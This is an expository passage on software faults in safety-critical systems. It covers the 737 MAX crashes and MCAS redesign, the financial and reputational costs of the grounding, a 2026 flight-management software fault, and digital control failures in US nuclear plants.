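Flight 610 left Jakarta at about 6:20 a.m. on 29 October with 189 people aboard. The cockpit voice recorder picked up no discussion of the previous flight's problems. The stick shaker started as the nose wheel lifted off, and the two pilots' displays soon showed different speeds and altitudes.

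When the crew first retracted the flaps, MCAS ran for about ten seconds. The captain had them extended again, which stopped MCAS. But the flight manuals did not mention MCAS, so the pilots had no way of knowing that extending the flaps had stopped it. About three minutes later the crew retracted the flaps again, with no recorded discussion, and MCAS resumed its commands.

KNKT's timeline lists 21 MCAS commands over about the next five minutes. The captain countered each one and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. The first officer was busy with the unreliable airspeed checklist, which he had started reading more than three and a half minutes after the captain first asked for its opening steps. He was also answering the air traffic controller, who gave eight heading changes. The crew had reported a flight control problem but had not declared an emergency.

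At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over, but did not mention how much trimming the aircraft needed. The trim was at 5.4 when the next command began, on a scale where 0 is fully nose-down.

| Local time | Trim movement | Trim afterwards | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | MCAS down, 8 seconds | 3.4 | |
| 6:31:08 | First officer up, 1 second | 3.5 | |
| 6:31:15 | MCAS down, 3 seconds, then first officer up, 1 second | 2.9 | 65 lb (29 kg) |
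| 6:31:19 | First officer up, 4 seconds | 3.4 | |
| 6:31:27 | MCAS down, 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb (37 kg) |
| 6:31:36 | First officer up, 2 seconds | 1.3 | |
| 6:31:43 | MCAS down, 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb (42 kg) |

The first officer pulled on the control column with up to 103 lb (47 kg) of force. The rules allow for no more than 75 lb, and only for a short time with both hands. By 6:31:46 the aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet per minute, and the flight data recording stopped eight seconds later. Everyone aboard died. Training records showed that the first officer had struggled with manual flying before, and KNKT thought his training and experience had not taught him to keep trimming until the column felt light again.

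### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 10 March 2019 another MAX left Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people aboard. According to KNKT's summary of the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019) by the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau of Ethiopia, the two vanes gave normal readings during the take-off roll. Shortly after lift-off, the left vane jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one read 15.3, and the stick shaker started.

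The crew engaged the autopilot, but it later disengaged, and four automatic nose-down commands followed. The pilots countered with the electric trim switches and then cut power to the trim motor, following the runaway-trim checklist. Only three of the four commands moved the stabiliser, presumably because one came while the motor had no power. The pilots found that manual trim was not working. The manual trim wheel is harder to turn at high speed, and the FAA later had a note added to the checklist that slowing down makes it easier. The aircraft crashed about 50 kilometres from the airport, killing everyone on board.

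This vane had failed for a different reason. The NTSB found that an impact, most likely with a bird, had broken it off. The agency gave the evidence to the Ethiopian investigators, who left it out of their final report.

### A hazard classed as "major"

A repair shop's mistake and a probable bird strike each led to the same sequence of commands because every MAX had the same logic. This is typical of a systematic fault. Tests against the requirements could not have revealed the fault, since the design called for the software to read one vane and repeat the command.

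Boeing's hazard assessment should have caught that one faulty angle-of-attack vane could trigger MCAS. Boeing classed an unintended MCAS command in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. This rating meant that Boeing did not have to work out which failures could cause such a command, as a hazardous or catastrophic rating would have required. That analysis would probably have revealed the problem with the vane.

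During development, Boeing extended MCAS from high speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, to low speeds, where the limit was 2.5 degrees. Pilots tried an unintended movement of 0.6 degrees in a simulator, but never one of 2.5 degrees. Boeing had some reason to treat the two as equivalent, since the stabiliser has less effect at low speed, but it could have tested this assumption in a simulator.

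Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated MCAS commands but judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to counter each one by trimming. Satcom Guru's *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019) objects that repetition gave MCAS unlimited authority, so it should have been classed as at least hazardous. The last minute of flight 610 supports this objection. The first officer trimmed nose-up for a total of 10 seconds and MCAS trimmed nose-down for at least 23, which took the stabiliser almost to its nose-down limit.

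Following FAA guidance, Boeing also assumed that pilots would react within three seconds. The simulator tests moved the stabiliser but did not reproduce the false sensor reading that might cause the movement, or the stick shaker and conflicting speed readings that would come with it. On flight 610, the captain pulled the column back within two seconds of the first MCAS command but did not use the trim switches until MCAS had run for ten seconds. The crew on the aircraft's previous flight had needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. In its safety recommendations, the NTSB found that the pilots did not respond as the hazard assessment had assumed.

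According to KNKT, Boeing knew of 25 stick-shaker activations on 737s in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, most of them caused by angle-of-attack failures. That rate, about one per 10 million hours, is 100 times below the limit for a major failure but 100 times above the limit for a catastrophic one. Classifying the failure as catastrophic would also have ruled out the design regardless of the rate, because single failures are banned in that class.

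### The redesign

The new software compares the readings from the two angle-of-attack vanes. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight. On the two crashed aircraft, the readings differed by about 21 and 59 degrees. Two readings are not enough to identify which sensor is wrong, but MCAS can switch off anyway because the aircraft can fly safely without it. This approach would not work for a function that must keep running, such as the A320's elevator control.

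When the vanes roughly agree, the computer compares their two readings with the last value it used and picks the middle of the three. For example, if the three values are 1, 2 and 4 degrees, it uses 2. This prevents a vane that swings rapidly back and forth from misleading the program.

MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold, and touching the trim switches no longer resets it. Another limit stops it while the elevators can still hold the aircraft level. Boeing said that the changes would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air accident from ever happening again. That claim seems justified for a vane with a large error. If the computer recognises that one vane has failed, however, MCAS relies on the other alone. A false reading from that second vane could then cause at most one MCAS movement of 2.5 degrees.

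The FAA also required every MAX to have the vane alert that had been missing, along with new pilot training and separation of some wiring. It spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. The changes were checked by a Technical Advisory Board (2020), a group of experts who had not worked on the original certification.

### The bit-flip tests of June 2019

Levin's *Delays in Boeing Max return began with simulator near-crash* reports that Boeing had almost finished rewriting the software when a simulator session went badly. According to HeraldNet, two FAA test pilots and a third pilot from the agency's evaluation group set up 33 scenarios that a rare microprocessor fault might cause. The testers flipped bits in one flight control computer to imitate particle strikes like the one Airbus later suspected in the A320. They chose faults whose effects would resemble the two accidents.

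The Register (2019) reported that the pilots lost control of the simulated aircraft. A source quoted in Engadget's *FAA discovers another potential risk with the Boeing 737 Max* (2019) said the test pilots had found it hard to recover within seconds. Fixing the vanes would not have helped, because a corrupted chip could trigger a nose-down command even when both vanes were working correctly.

Older 737s had flown more than 200 million hours with the same computer and never had this failure. By the arithmetic used earlier for flight software, that record supports a claim of about one failure in 67 million hours, well short of one in a billion hours. The record also comes from aircraft without MCAS. The FAA called the failure extremely remote but still required a fix, because a safe outcome depended on how fast the pilots reacted.

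Until then, one computer had been active and the other a backup, as AVweb's *Boeing Redesigning Max Control System* explains. Now each computer calculates what the trim command should be and compares the result with what the other is sending. If they disagree for a total of one second, the computer that detected the disagreement takes over and blocks the other's commands. At MCAS's rate, the stabiliser would move only about a quarter of a degree in that time. Early versions raised false alarms. During a test flight, a warning light came on because the two computers were working from slightly different data, and Boeing had to revise the software again.

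This cross-check would not have prevented either crash. The backup computer uses the active computer's sensor data, so a false angle reading would have led both to calculate the same wrong command. The cross-check is for random errors in one computer, and comparing the vanes protects against false readings.

### The dispute over blame

According to FlightGlobal, Boeing at first defended its design by saying that pilots could disable MCAS by following the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight had done so without knowing that MCAS existed. The FAA concluded from that flight that an average crew could do the same, and on 7 November 2018 it ordered airlines to use a revised version of the procedure. One success was weak evidence for that conclusion, especially because the crew had a third pilot in the cockpit and a captain who knew about the new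 sensor.

The Ethiopian crew should have known more about MCAS, because the NTSB says Boeing had sent information about it to every operator four months before the crash. Pilots received instructions but no formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The Ethiopian final report blamed only Boeing and called the dive unrecoverable. The NTSB (2022) replied that the crew could have recovered with appropriate management under the procedures of the time, and it took the unusual step of publishing its comments itself. French investigators also criticized the report, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The critics seem right that the report should have examined the crew's actions. But the pilots did cut power to the trim motor, as instructed, and then could not trim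 by hand, so it is too simple to say that they ignored the procedure.

Maintenance failures clearly contributed to the first accident. A proper check of the new sensor, or a fuller log entry the night before, could have kept the aircraft on the ground. The Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). But if a bird broke the vane on the second aircraft, none of the maintenance failures could explain that crash.

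The best evidence that the software mattered most comes from older aircraft. Boeing's records for 2001 to 2018 include 26 flights on earlier 737s in which the stick shaker went off. Eighteen returned to the airport, three diverted, four continued to their destinations, and the records do not show what the crew of the other flight decided. Those crews also faced confusing warnings, and some were probably no better trained than the pilots who died, but MCAS was not pushing the nose down. On the MAX, two of the three known flights with a false angle-of-attack reading and active MCAS crashed.

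The software's faults do not explain why Boeing and the FAA accepted it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* has a chapter on production pressure at Boeing. The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* cites a finding that pressure over schedule, cost and production had compromised safety.

The FAA's conduct between the crashes is harder to defend than its original approval. Michael Stumo, whose daughter died on the Ethiopian flight, told the US Senate that an internal FAA assessment of 3 December 2018 had projected at least 15 more crashes without a fix (Stumo, 2020, *Statement of Michael Stumo*). The FAA says that soon after the first crash it told Boeing to correct the software. But it let the MAX keep flying with the old version for more than four months, relying on pilots to recognise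 the failure and respond in time.

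## What software faults in the 737 MAX cost, from 2019 to 2026

In January 2020, ten months into the grounding, Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost the company $18.6 billion. That is about 39 times the $475 million that the Pentium's division fault cost Intel, and it excludes fines, lawsuits and losses to suppliers and passengers. Correcting the software accounted for a tiny part of the cost, most of which came from aircraft that Boeing could not deliver and airlines could not fly.

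### Boeing's own estimate

FlightGlobal (2020) breaks Boeing's January estimate into three parts. The last column of the table comes from *Boeing's 737 Max debacle could be the most expensive corporate blunder ever* (Isidore, 2020), a CNN article that added up Boeing's disclosures the day before the US grounding ended.

| Cost | January 2020 | November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to airlines | $8.3 billion | $8.6 billion |
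| Higher cost of building 737s | $6.3 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Idle and slow production | $4.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Total | $18.6 billion | $19.9 billion |

The second item, $6.3 billion, was profit that Boeing no longer expected to make on 737s, many of them still unbuilt, rather than a bill it paid in 2019. Boeing spreads the expected cost of a large batch of aircraft evenly over the whole batch, including those it has not yet built, and slower production makes each one more expensive. As an invented example, suppose a factory has overheads of $1 billion a year and takes five years instead of four to build 1,000 aircraft. Each aircraft then costs $1 million more, and the manufacturer earns that much less on each delivery.

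The third item is the cost of the months when the factory was idle or ran far below its normal rate. Boeing planned to record these costs as they arose, mostly during 2020 (Boeing, 2020). They still came to $468 million in the last quarter of that year (Boeing, 2021).

Fortune (2020) reported that some analysts thought the January charges were too low. They were right, but the charges for these three items were too low by only about 7%.

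Adding Boeing's fall in revenue or its net loss to the $18.6 billion would count some losses twice. Boeing delivered 380 airliners in 2019, down from 806 the year before, and its airliner division's revenue fell by $25 billion (Boeing, 2020). Much of that revenue was delayed rather than lost, because Boeing had already built many of the undelivered aircraft and would collect most of the price on delivery. The company's net loss of $636 million for 2019 already includes part of the $18.6 billion.

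Boeing's payments to airlines settled a charge it had already booked, so counting them as a new cost would be a third mistake. Boeing still owed $5.5 billion of this compensation at the start of 2021, $2.9 billion a year later and $1.9 billion at the end of 2022. About $0.8 billion of that remainder was to be given as lower prices on future deliveries, and most of the cash was due after 2023. Boeing changed its estimate by only $30 million over the two years, so it seems to have estimated this part of the cost well.

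### Storage, layoffs and cancelled flights

The repair cost airlines very little. The FAA's estimates of labour and parts came to thousands of dollars per aircraft, not millions.

Storage added to the cost because Boeing kept building the MAX through 2019 without being able to deliver it. Parked airliners need regular maintenance, and Boeing had to update and test each one before a customer would take it. The number of 737s in Boeing's inventory was still about 335 at the end of 2021 and 250 a year later, although not all of these aircraft dated from the grounding.

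When Boeing stopped production in January 2020, it moved its own 737 workers to other jobs. But Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselages in Wichita, Kansas, depended on the MAX for more than half its revenue and announced 2,800 layoffs that month. General Electric (GE), which makes the engines in a joint venture with the French company Safran, said the grounding had reduced its cash flow by $1.4 billion in 2019. GE recovered some of that money when deliveries resumed, but workers laid off in Wichita couldn't recover their lost wages in the same way. Boeing's estimate excludes both the lost wages and GE's lost cash flow.

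Airlines had to cancel flights, keep older aircraft in service and pay pilots who had no aircraft to fly. Southwest estimated that the disruption reduced its 2019 operating income by $828 million, and American estimated that it reduced its pre-tax income by about $540 million. Adding these figures to Boeing's $8.3 billion would also be a mistake, because it would count Boeing's compensation to the airlines twice. If an airline loses $800 million and Boeing pays it $500 million, their combined loss is still $800 million, of which Boeing bears $500 million and the airline $300 million.

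### Cancelled orders

Estimates of the cost of lost orders vary most. A widely repeated estimate of Boeing's indirect losses is more than $60 billion, from about 1,200 cancelled MAX orders, but this counts the aircraft's sales value rather than the lost profit. At an illustrative profit margin of 15%, the lost profit would be about $9 billion. The loss would be smaller if other airlines took over the cancelled orders' production slots.

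The pandemic also makes it hard to tell which orders Boeing lost because of the grounding. AirInsight, an aviation consultancy, calculates that Boeing's order backlog fell by $130 billion between 2018 and 2020, and attributes the fall to the MAX and to customers' ability to cancel orders for late aircraft. The backlog was about $490 billion at the end of 2018 and $463 billion a year later, so only about a fifth of the fall came before the pandemic. The grounding still mattered in 2020, because the pandemic gave airlines a reason to cancel and contracts generally let them do so without penalty when an aircraft was a year late.

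Airbus delivered 863 airliners in 2019, only 63 more than the year before, while Boeing's deliveries fell by 426. Airbus had already sold most of the A320s it could build for years ahead, so an airline that gave up on the MAX would have faced a long wait.

Orders later recovered. Boeing sold 164 MAX aircraft in the last quarter of 2021 (Boeing, 2022), and its *2024 annual report* describes the model as sold out to the end of the decade. These orders are weak evidence of trust, though, because the market has only two large suppliers.

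### Settlements and the end of the criminal case

In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA about MCAS. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing improved its compliance and paid $2.5 billion. The agreement added only $743.6 million to Boeing's costs, because the other $1.77 billion was compensation to airlines that Boeing had already booked. Newspapers often add the full $2.5 billion to the cost of the grounding, which counts that compensation twice.

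In January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9. In May the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement's terms. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December, partly because of how the government would choose an independent monitor. In 2025 the department offered an agreement without a guilty plea, and O'Connor dismissed the case that November. He did not think the new agreement secured enough accountability, but concluded that he had no power to refuse it on that ground.

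| Year | What Boeing agreed to pay or spend | Amount | New cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | Yes |
| 2021 | Fund for the victims' families | $500 million | Yes |
| 2021 | Compensation to airlines | $1.77 billion | No, already booked |
| 2022 | Penalty for misleading investors | $200 million | Yes |
| 2025 | Further criminal penalty | $243.6 million | Yes |
| 2025 | Further payments to families | $444.5 million | Yes |
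| 2025 | Safety and compliance programmes | $455 million | Partly |

The new items add up to just under $2.1 billion, about a tenth of the $19.9 billion. Boeing might have spent some of the compliance money anyway, but the total leaves out most of the families' lawsuits, which Boeing largely settled in private. Its insurers probably paid a good share of the cost of those lawsuits. In November 2025, in the first of these cases to reach a verdict, a Chicago jury awarded more than $28 million to the family of one passenger on the Ethiopian flight.

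The sums are small compared with the losses from the grounding itself. A company concerned only with money would have had far more reason to fear losing deliveries than to fear the courts.

### Closer supervision

The FAA stopped letting Boeing's employees sign off new MAX aircraft in 2019. It lifted the grounding order in November 2020, according to Boeing's annual report, but began returning some of the sign-off work to the company only in September 2025.

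Congress also passed a stricter law, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The MAX 10 is the first airliner that the FAA has certified under all of the law's requirements, according to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026). It first flew in June 2021 and was certified in October 2026, after 976 test flights. Part of the delay was due to other problems, including the design of the engines' anti-icing system. By October 2029, existing MAX aircraft must also have a better defence against false angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings. The crews of both crashed aircraft had to think while one such warning, the stick shaker, was running.

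This section excludes the production limit that the FAA imposed in 2024, because software did not cause it. The limit followed the blowout of a panel that workers had refitted without its bolts.

### How researchers measure lost trust

None of these figures measures reputation directly. Economists usually estimate it from share prices, on the theory that investors mark a company down at once for everything they expect it to lose. They first work out how the shares would have moved without the bad news, given the movement of the whole market. The difference between the actual and expected movement is the abnormal return. They multiply this by the company's market value, then subtract the losses that have another explanation:

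reputational loss = abnormal fall in market value − (fines + repairs + compensation + other direct costs)

A hypothetical aircraft maker is worth $100 billion, and its shares normally rise and fall in step with the market. When a regulator grounds its main model, the shares fall 10% over two days while the market rises 2%. The abnormal return is therefore −12%, a loss of $12 billion.

| Hypothetical case | Amount |
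|---|---|
| Abnormal fall in market value | $12.0 billion |
| Expected compensation to airlines | −$5.0 billion |
| Expected production costs | −$2.5 billion |
| Expected fines and settlements | −$1.0 billion |
| Expected repairs | −$0.5 billion |
| Remainder, counted as reputational loss | $3.0 billion |

The remainder, counted as reputational loss, is a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers. It would be zero if investors had expected direct costs of $12 billion instead of $9 billion. The calculation depends on the costs investors expected on those two days, which nobody recorded, rather than the costs that eventually arose.

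Calling whatever is left "reputational" also overstates the damage to reputation. The remainder includes sales that the company will lose because the aircraft is late, as well as those it will lose because customers distrust it. Investors will already have allowed for lost sales, so a researcher who has measured the fall in market value should not add the cancelled orders to it.

The theory predicts the largest reputational losses when the people harmed are also the company's customers. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that the value of polluters' shares fell by about the amount of their legal penalties, so almost none of the loss was reputational. A factory's neighbours may be angry about pollution, but they don't buy its products. Boeing's case lies between the two, because its customers, the airlines, lost money, while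 the people who died were the airlines' customers.

### The dispute over recalls

The best-known study of this kind, *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985), compared the fall in car and drug manufacturers' shares after recalls with the direct cost of repairing or destroying the products. Shareholders lost much more than the direct cost. Competitors' shares fell too, which suggests that a recall can damage trust in a whole type of product.

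Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) reanalyzed the car recalls in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers: A Reexamination*. After correcting what they saw as errors in the choice and treatment of the data, they found little evidence that recalls affected the share prices of the manufacturers or their competitors.

The reply is persuasive about ordinary car recalls. Carmakers announce them so often that one more may give investors little new information, and the news often leaks before the official date. But the reply did not re-examine the drug recalls, and its argument is hard to apply to the MAX, because a grounding that stops a company delivering its main product is a far larger event than a free repair at a dealer.

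### What happened to Boeing's shares

The same method gives a rough figure for the MAX. Boeing's shares closed at $422.54 on Friday 8 March 2019, two days before the Ethiopian crash, and at $375.41 the following Tuesday. They fell 11.2%, while the S&P 500 index of large US companies rose 1.8%. If Boeing's shares would otherwise have followed the index, the abnormal return was about −13%. The company was worth about $239 billion, so the abnormal loss was about $31 billion.

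Subtracting the eventual direct costs of $19.9 billion leaves $11 billion as the loss from damage to Boeing's reputation. But hardly anyone in March 2019 expected the grounding to last 20 months, and Boeing estimated compensation at only $5.6 billion before the January 2020 update. If investors in March 2019 expected direct costs of $5 billion, the reputational loss would be $26 billion.

The choice of dates matters even more. By 19 February 2020, just before the pandemic hit the markets, Boeing's shares were at about $340 and the index had risen 23%. Measured over those 11 months, the abnormal loss is roughly $100 billion. Some of it had other causes, such as the failed test flight of Boeing's Starliner spacecraft, and a longer period always includes more of them. Investors probably expected to lose more than Boeing's own estimate, but how much of the excess was due to distrust is unknown.

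### Would passengers fly on it?

Surveys suggested that many passengers would avoid the aircraft. In spring 2019, the bank Barclays asked about 1,800 flyers in North America and Europe. Nearly half said they would wait at least a year after the MAX returned to service before flying on it, and about half said they would choose another type of aircraft if they could.

Passengers seem to have been willing to fly on the MAX after it returned to service. Boeing told investors in January 2021 that five airlines had flown it more than 2,700 times since its return, and that the share of seats filled was close to the average for those airlines' whole fleets (Statementdog's transcript of the call, *波音 (BA) 2020 Q4 法說會逐字稿*).

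Boeing had an interest in that answer, which came from conversations with airlines during a pandemic winter when few people were flying. It is still more informative than the survey, because telling a pollster that you would avoid an aircraft is easier than avoiding it, which means checking the type before booking and perhaps paying more or flying at a less convenient time. A fuller test would compare fares and bookings for a MAX and an older 737 on the same route and day.

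### The flight management fault of 2026

On 26 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported another software fault in the MAX. The fault is in versions U14 and U14.1 of the software for the flight management computer, which stores the planned route and calculates the altitudes and speeds along it. GE Aerospace developed the software for Boeing.

The glitch appears when a crew abandons a landing and then changes the route stored in the computer. CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* adds two conditions, a precision approach and an engaged autopilot. The autopilot can then drop from vertical navigation, the mode in which it follows the computer's limits on height and speed, to a simpler mode.

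Suppose the route requires the aircraft to stay at or below 3,000 feet until it passes a certain point, then climb to 5,000. In vertical navigation, the autopilot levels off at 3,000 feet by itself. In the simpler mode, it would climb straight to 5,000 if the pilots had selected that height, so they would have to remember the lower limit while flying close to the ground, just after a failed landing and perhaps in bad weather.

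This is a systematic fault, like the one in MCAS, but it makes the autopilot stop giving one kind of help, and the displays clearly show this. MCAS moved the stabiliser against the pilots' efforts, and nothing in the cockpit showed them what it was doing.

### When Boeing knew

The Canadian airline WestJet told Boeing about the fault in November 2024. Ostrower (2026), in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions*, writes that the fault first appeared in operation, while The Jerusalem Post's *Airlines may refuse delivery as FAA to certify Boeing jet* repeats a report that it happened on a test flight. The test-flight account fits better with WestJet's statement that it had had no problems in service.

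| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | WestJet reports the fault to Boeing |
| February 2025 | Boeing decides that it is not a safety issue |
| 3 August 2026 | FAA certifies the MAX 7, with version U14 |
| Late August 2026 | Boeing tells all 737 operators |
| 26 September | The fault becomes public |
| 28 September | FAA holds up the MAX 10, and Boeing's shares fall 6.9% |
| 2 October | FAA panel finds no safety concern |
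| 20 October | FAA certifies the MAX 10 |

Boeing therefore knew about the fault for about 21 months before it told its other customers. According to AirNav Radar's *FAA Reviews Software Issue on Boeing 737 MAX*, Boeing opened a formal safety review only after operators had sent more information. It had handled the missing vane alert in a similar way, finding the fault in 2017, judging it harmless and leaving it for a later update. Boeing's judgement looks sounder this time, since the FAA reached the same conclusion. But pilots can prepare more easily for a fault they know about, and a short notice in 2025 would have cost Boeing almost nothing.

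The permanent correction is due in early 2028, more than three years after WestJet's report. TechSpot's *Southwest and United don't want Boeing's newest 737 MAX software* (2026) reports that Boeing is trying to bring the date forward and that, according to the August notice, pilots would receive further guidance by November. FAA head Bryan Bedford suggested that GE might work faster now that the fault was receiving so much attention. Unlike Intel's microcode updates, the corrected software must repeat much of the certification process.

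*FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn't a safety hazard* (Johnsson, 2026) reports that the FAA's experts cleared the software because pilots keep full control and the indications are "clear and unambiguous". The agency chose to send airlines a non-binding information bulletin instead of an airworthiness directive. That seems reasonable for a fault that adds to the crew's work in a rare situation. But it depends on pilots noticing the change of mode and responding well, and the same kind of assumption failed badly in 2018. Pilots now have one clear indication to notice, without the false stall warning and conflicting speed readings that crews faced then.

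### Why airlines refused the software

United said it would not accept aircraft with the affected software version, and Southwest asked for an older version. Boeing began putting the earlier software back on new jets so that it could keep delivering them, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Rolling Back 737 Software To Keep MAX Deliveries Flowing* (2026). As with the Airbus A320 in 2025, having an approved older version made the immediate problem much easier to solve.

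Ostrower found that US airlines had been avoiding U14 for years because of its many other faults, and had stayed with U13, which was nearly ten years old. The Jerusalem Post relays one description of U13 as the "lesser of the two evils". The airlines' doubts came from experience with one product and started before the autumn's headlines. They went on accepting and flying the MAX, so the refusals don't show that they had stopped trusting Boeing.

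Not every airline objected. WestJet was using the software and did not see a safety concern. In a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times (2026), three of its pilots said they knew of no problems with it during missed approaches, when pilots abandon a landing. This is weak evidence, because missed approaches are rare and three pilots could easily never encounter the fault. Nobody could say how many aircraft had the software, because airlines don't have to tell Boeing when they update it.

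### Distrust or fear of delay?

Reuters attributed the 6.9% fall in Boeing's shares to fear that the MAX 10 would be late. The timing supports this only weakly. The fault became public on a Saturday and the FAA announced the delay the following Monday, so investors responded to both on the same trading day. That day's closing price can't show how much of the fall each caused. The 6.9% is also not adjusted for the rest of the market's movement.

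If Boeing was worth $150 billion, the fall came to roughly $10 billion. Ryan gives 1,555 orders for the MAX 10, worth about $93 billion at an assumed $60 million each. If all those deliveries slipped by six months and Boeing's cost of capital were 8% a year, the delay would cost it at most about $3.7 billion. The true figure would be lower, because Boeing would also pay many of its own bills later.

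On these assumptions, a short delay explains only about a third of the fall. Investors must also have allowed for compensation, cancellations or something worse. Even a 5% chance of a second grounding, with another $100 billion loss like the one between March 2019 and February 2020, would by itself take $5 billion off the company's value.

In that sense the crashes probably still affected Boeing's share price. If a manufacturer with a cleaner record had announced the same fault, its shares might have hardly moved. But investors were afraid of what a fault at Boeing might lead to, which is different from refusing to trust its aircraft in general. Airlines had ordered the MAX 10 in large numbers, and they kept those orders after the news. The evidence fits distrust of one software version and nervousness about Boeing's schedule better than a lasting loss of faith in the MAX. If that is right,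 most of the $10 billion should have returned once the FAA certified the aircraft. A persistent gap between Boeing's shares and the market would be evidence against this explanation.

The MAX 8 and MAX 9 can use either version of the software, but the MAX 7 and MAX 10 currently run only on U14. New aircraft generally have to match the design that the FAA certified, so Boeing may not be able to deliver those two models with U13. *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Boeing expects to deliver the first MAX 10s in 2027, up to a year before the correction is due. United, the largest customer, has 167 on firm order. If United keeps to its position, Boeing will have to finish the software sooner, get approval for the old version or park some of those aircraft.

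## Digital control failures in nuclear plants and what they cost

US nuclear plants have to report significant failures to their regulator, the NRC, so there is a public record of how their digital equipment fails. Digital faults caused 19 of about 340 unplanned reactor trips from 2016 to 2023. A trip costs the plant's owner roughly $1 million a day in lost sales, far less than the cost of grounding the 737 MAX. But if there were a serious accident, every other reactor owner in the country would have to help pay for it.

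### Control systems and protection systems

Control systems run a nuclear plant from minute to minute. The feedwater control system, for example, compares the water level in the reactor or its steam generators with a target and adjusts valves or pumps to correct the level. Protection systems rarely have to act. If the water level falls too low, they trip the reactor by inserting the control rods and may also start emergency pumps.

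Because a control system is always working, its failures usually show up quickly. A protection system can be broken for months before anyone notices, so technicians have to test it regularly. Suppose that hidden failures disable a channel at a rate of 1,500 FIT, or 1.5 per million hours, and that technicians test it every three months (2,190 hours). A failure stays hidden for half that time on average, so the chance that the channel is broken when the plant needs it is about

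1.5 × 10⁻⁶ × 2,190 / 2 ≈ 0.0016

The chance would be four times as high with yearly tests. More frequent testing helps much less with software faults, because a routine test will pass every time if it never supplies the inputs that trigger the fault.

A protection system can fail by not acting when it should or by acting when it shouldn't. Designers can make either failure rarer by changing the number of channels and the votes needed for a trip, but this sometimes makes the other failure more common. Suppose each channel fails to act once in 1,000 demands and gives a false alarm in one week out of 100. If the channels fail independently, and two false alarms in the same week count as simultaneous, the results are as follows.

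| Voting rule | Chance of failing to act on demand | Chance of a needless trip in a week |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Either of two channels | 1 in a million | 1 in 50 |
| Both of two channels | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any two of four channels | 4 in a billion | 1 in 1,700 |

The four-channel arrangement does better than a single channel on both counts, although common-cause failures make the real chance of failing to act much higher than 4 in a billion.

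Needless trips are common among digital failures. The NRC reproduces a count of 62 digital failures from 1990 to 1993, of which 24 were needless trips or other unwanted actions by plant systems. But some unplanned trips are necessary. If a faulty control system cuts off the reactor's water, the water level falls and the protection system correctly shuts the reactor down. The count of 19 trips doesn't separate needless trips from necessary ones.

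### Forty-three failures in eight years

NUREG/CR-7313, the NRC's June 2026 study of digital failures, identified 43 digital failures among the 1,580 event reports that plants filed from 2016 to 2023. Its analysts searched the reports for words such as "software", "processor" and "memory", then read the 206 that matched to confirm which were digital failures. They classed 23 as hardware failures and 20 as software failures.

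The study gives the causes as percentages, which convert to these numbers of events.

| Type | Cause | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Design, manufacture or installation | 8 |
| Hardware | Human error, such as poor maintenance or calibration | 7 |
| Hardware | Ageing, wear or another internal fault in a component | 5 |
| Hardware | Environment, such as electrical noise | 1 |
| Hardware | Other | 2 |
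| Software | Design and modelling errors | 9 |
| Software | Incorrect logic settings | 5 |
| Software | Wrong configuration or setpoint | 5 |
| Software | Inadequate procedure | 1 |

Only five of the 43 failures were clearly random hardware failures in the usual sense, though some of the manufacturing defects might also qualify. The share was similar in an older NRC review, where 9 of 79 digital events from 1990 to 1993 were random component failures. A failure rate in FIT, which covers only random failures, would therefore leave out most of what went wrong in these plants.

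Steam turbine control systems accounted for 21% of the failures and feedwater control systems for 19%. Reactor protection systems accounted for 7%, or about three events in eight years. The lower share doesn't prove that protection systems are more reliable, because turbine and feedwater controls were probably among the first systems that plants converted to digital equipment, so there may be more of them to fail.

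About 66% of the failures came to light during normal operation and 24% during testing. Calibration, troubleshooting and maintenance revealed the rest. The 24% is a reason to keep testing, since it is better to find a failure in a test than during an emergency. The reactor was producing power during 93% of the failures studied. US reactors run about 90% of the time, so this is roughly what we would expect if failures were equally likely in any state.

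Nineteen trips in eight years is a low rate. The United States had about 96 reactors over the period, so digital faults caused about one trip per reactor every 40 years.

### Are digital failures becoming more common?

Digital failures made up 1.4% of all event reports in 2016 and 5.6% in 2023. The share rose mainly because the total number of reports fell from 364 to 144, while the number of digital failures rose only from five to eight. The analysts did not test any trend for statistical significance.

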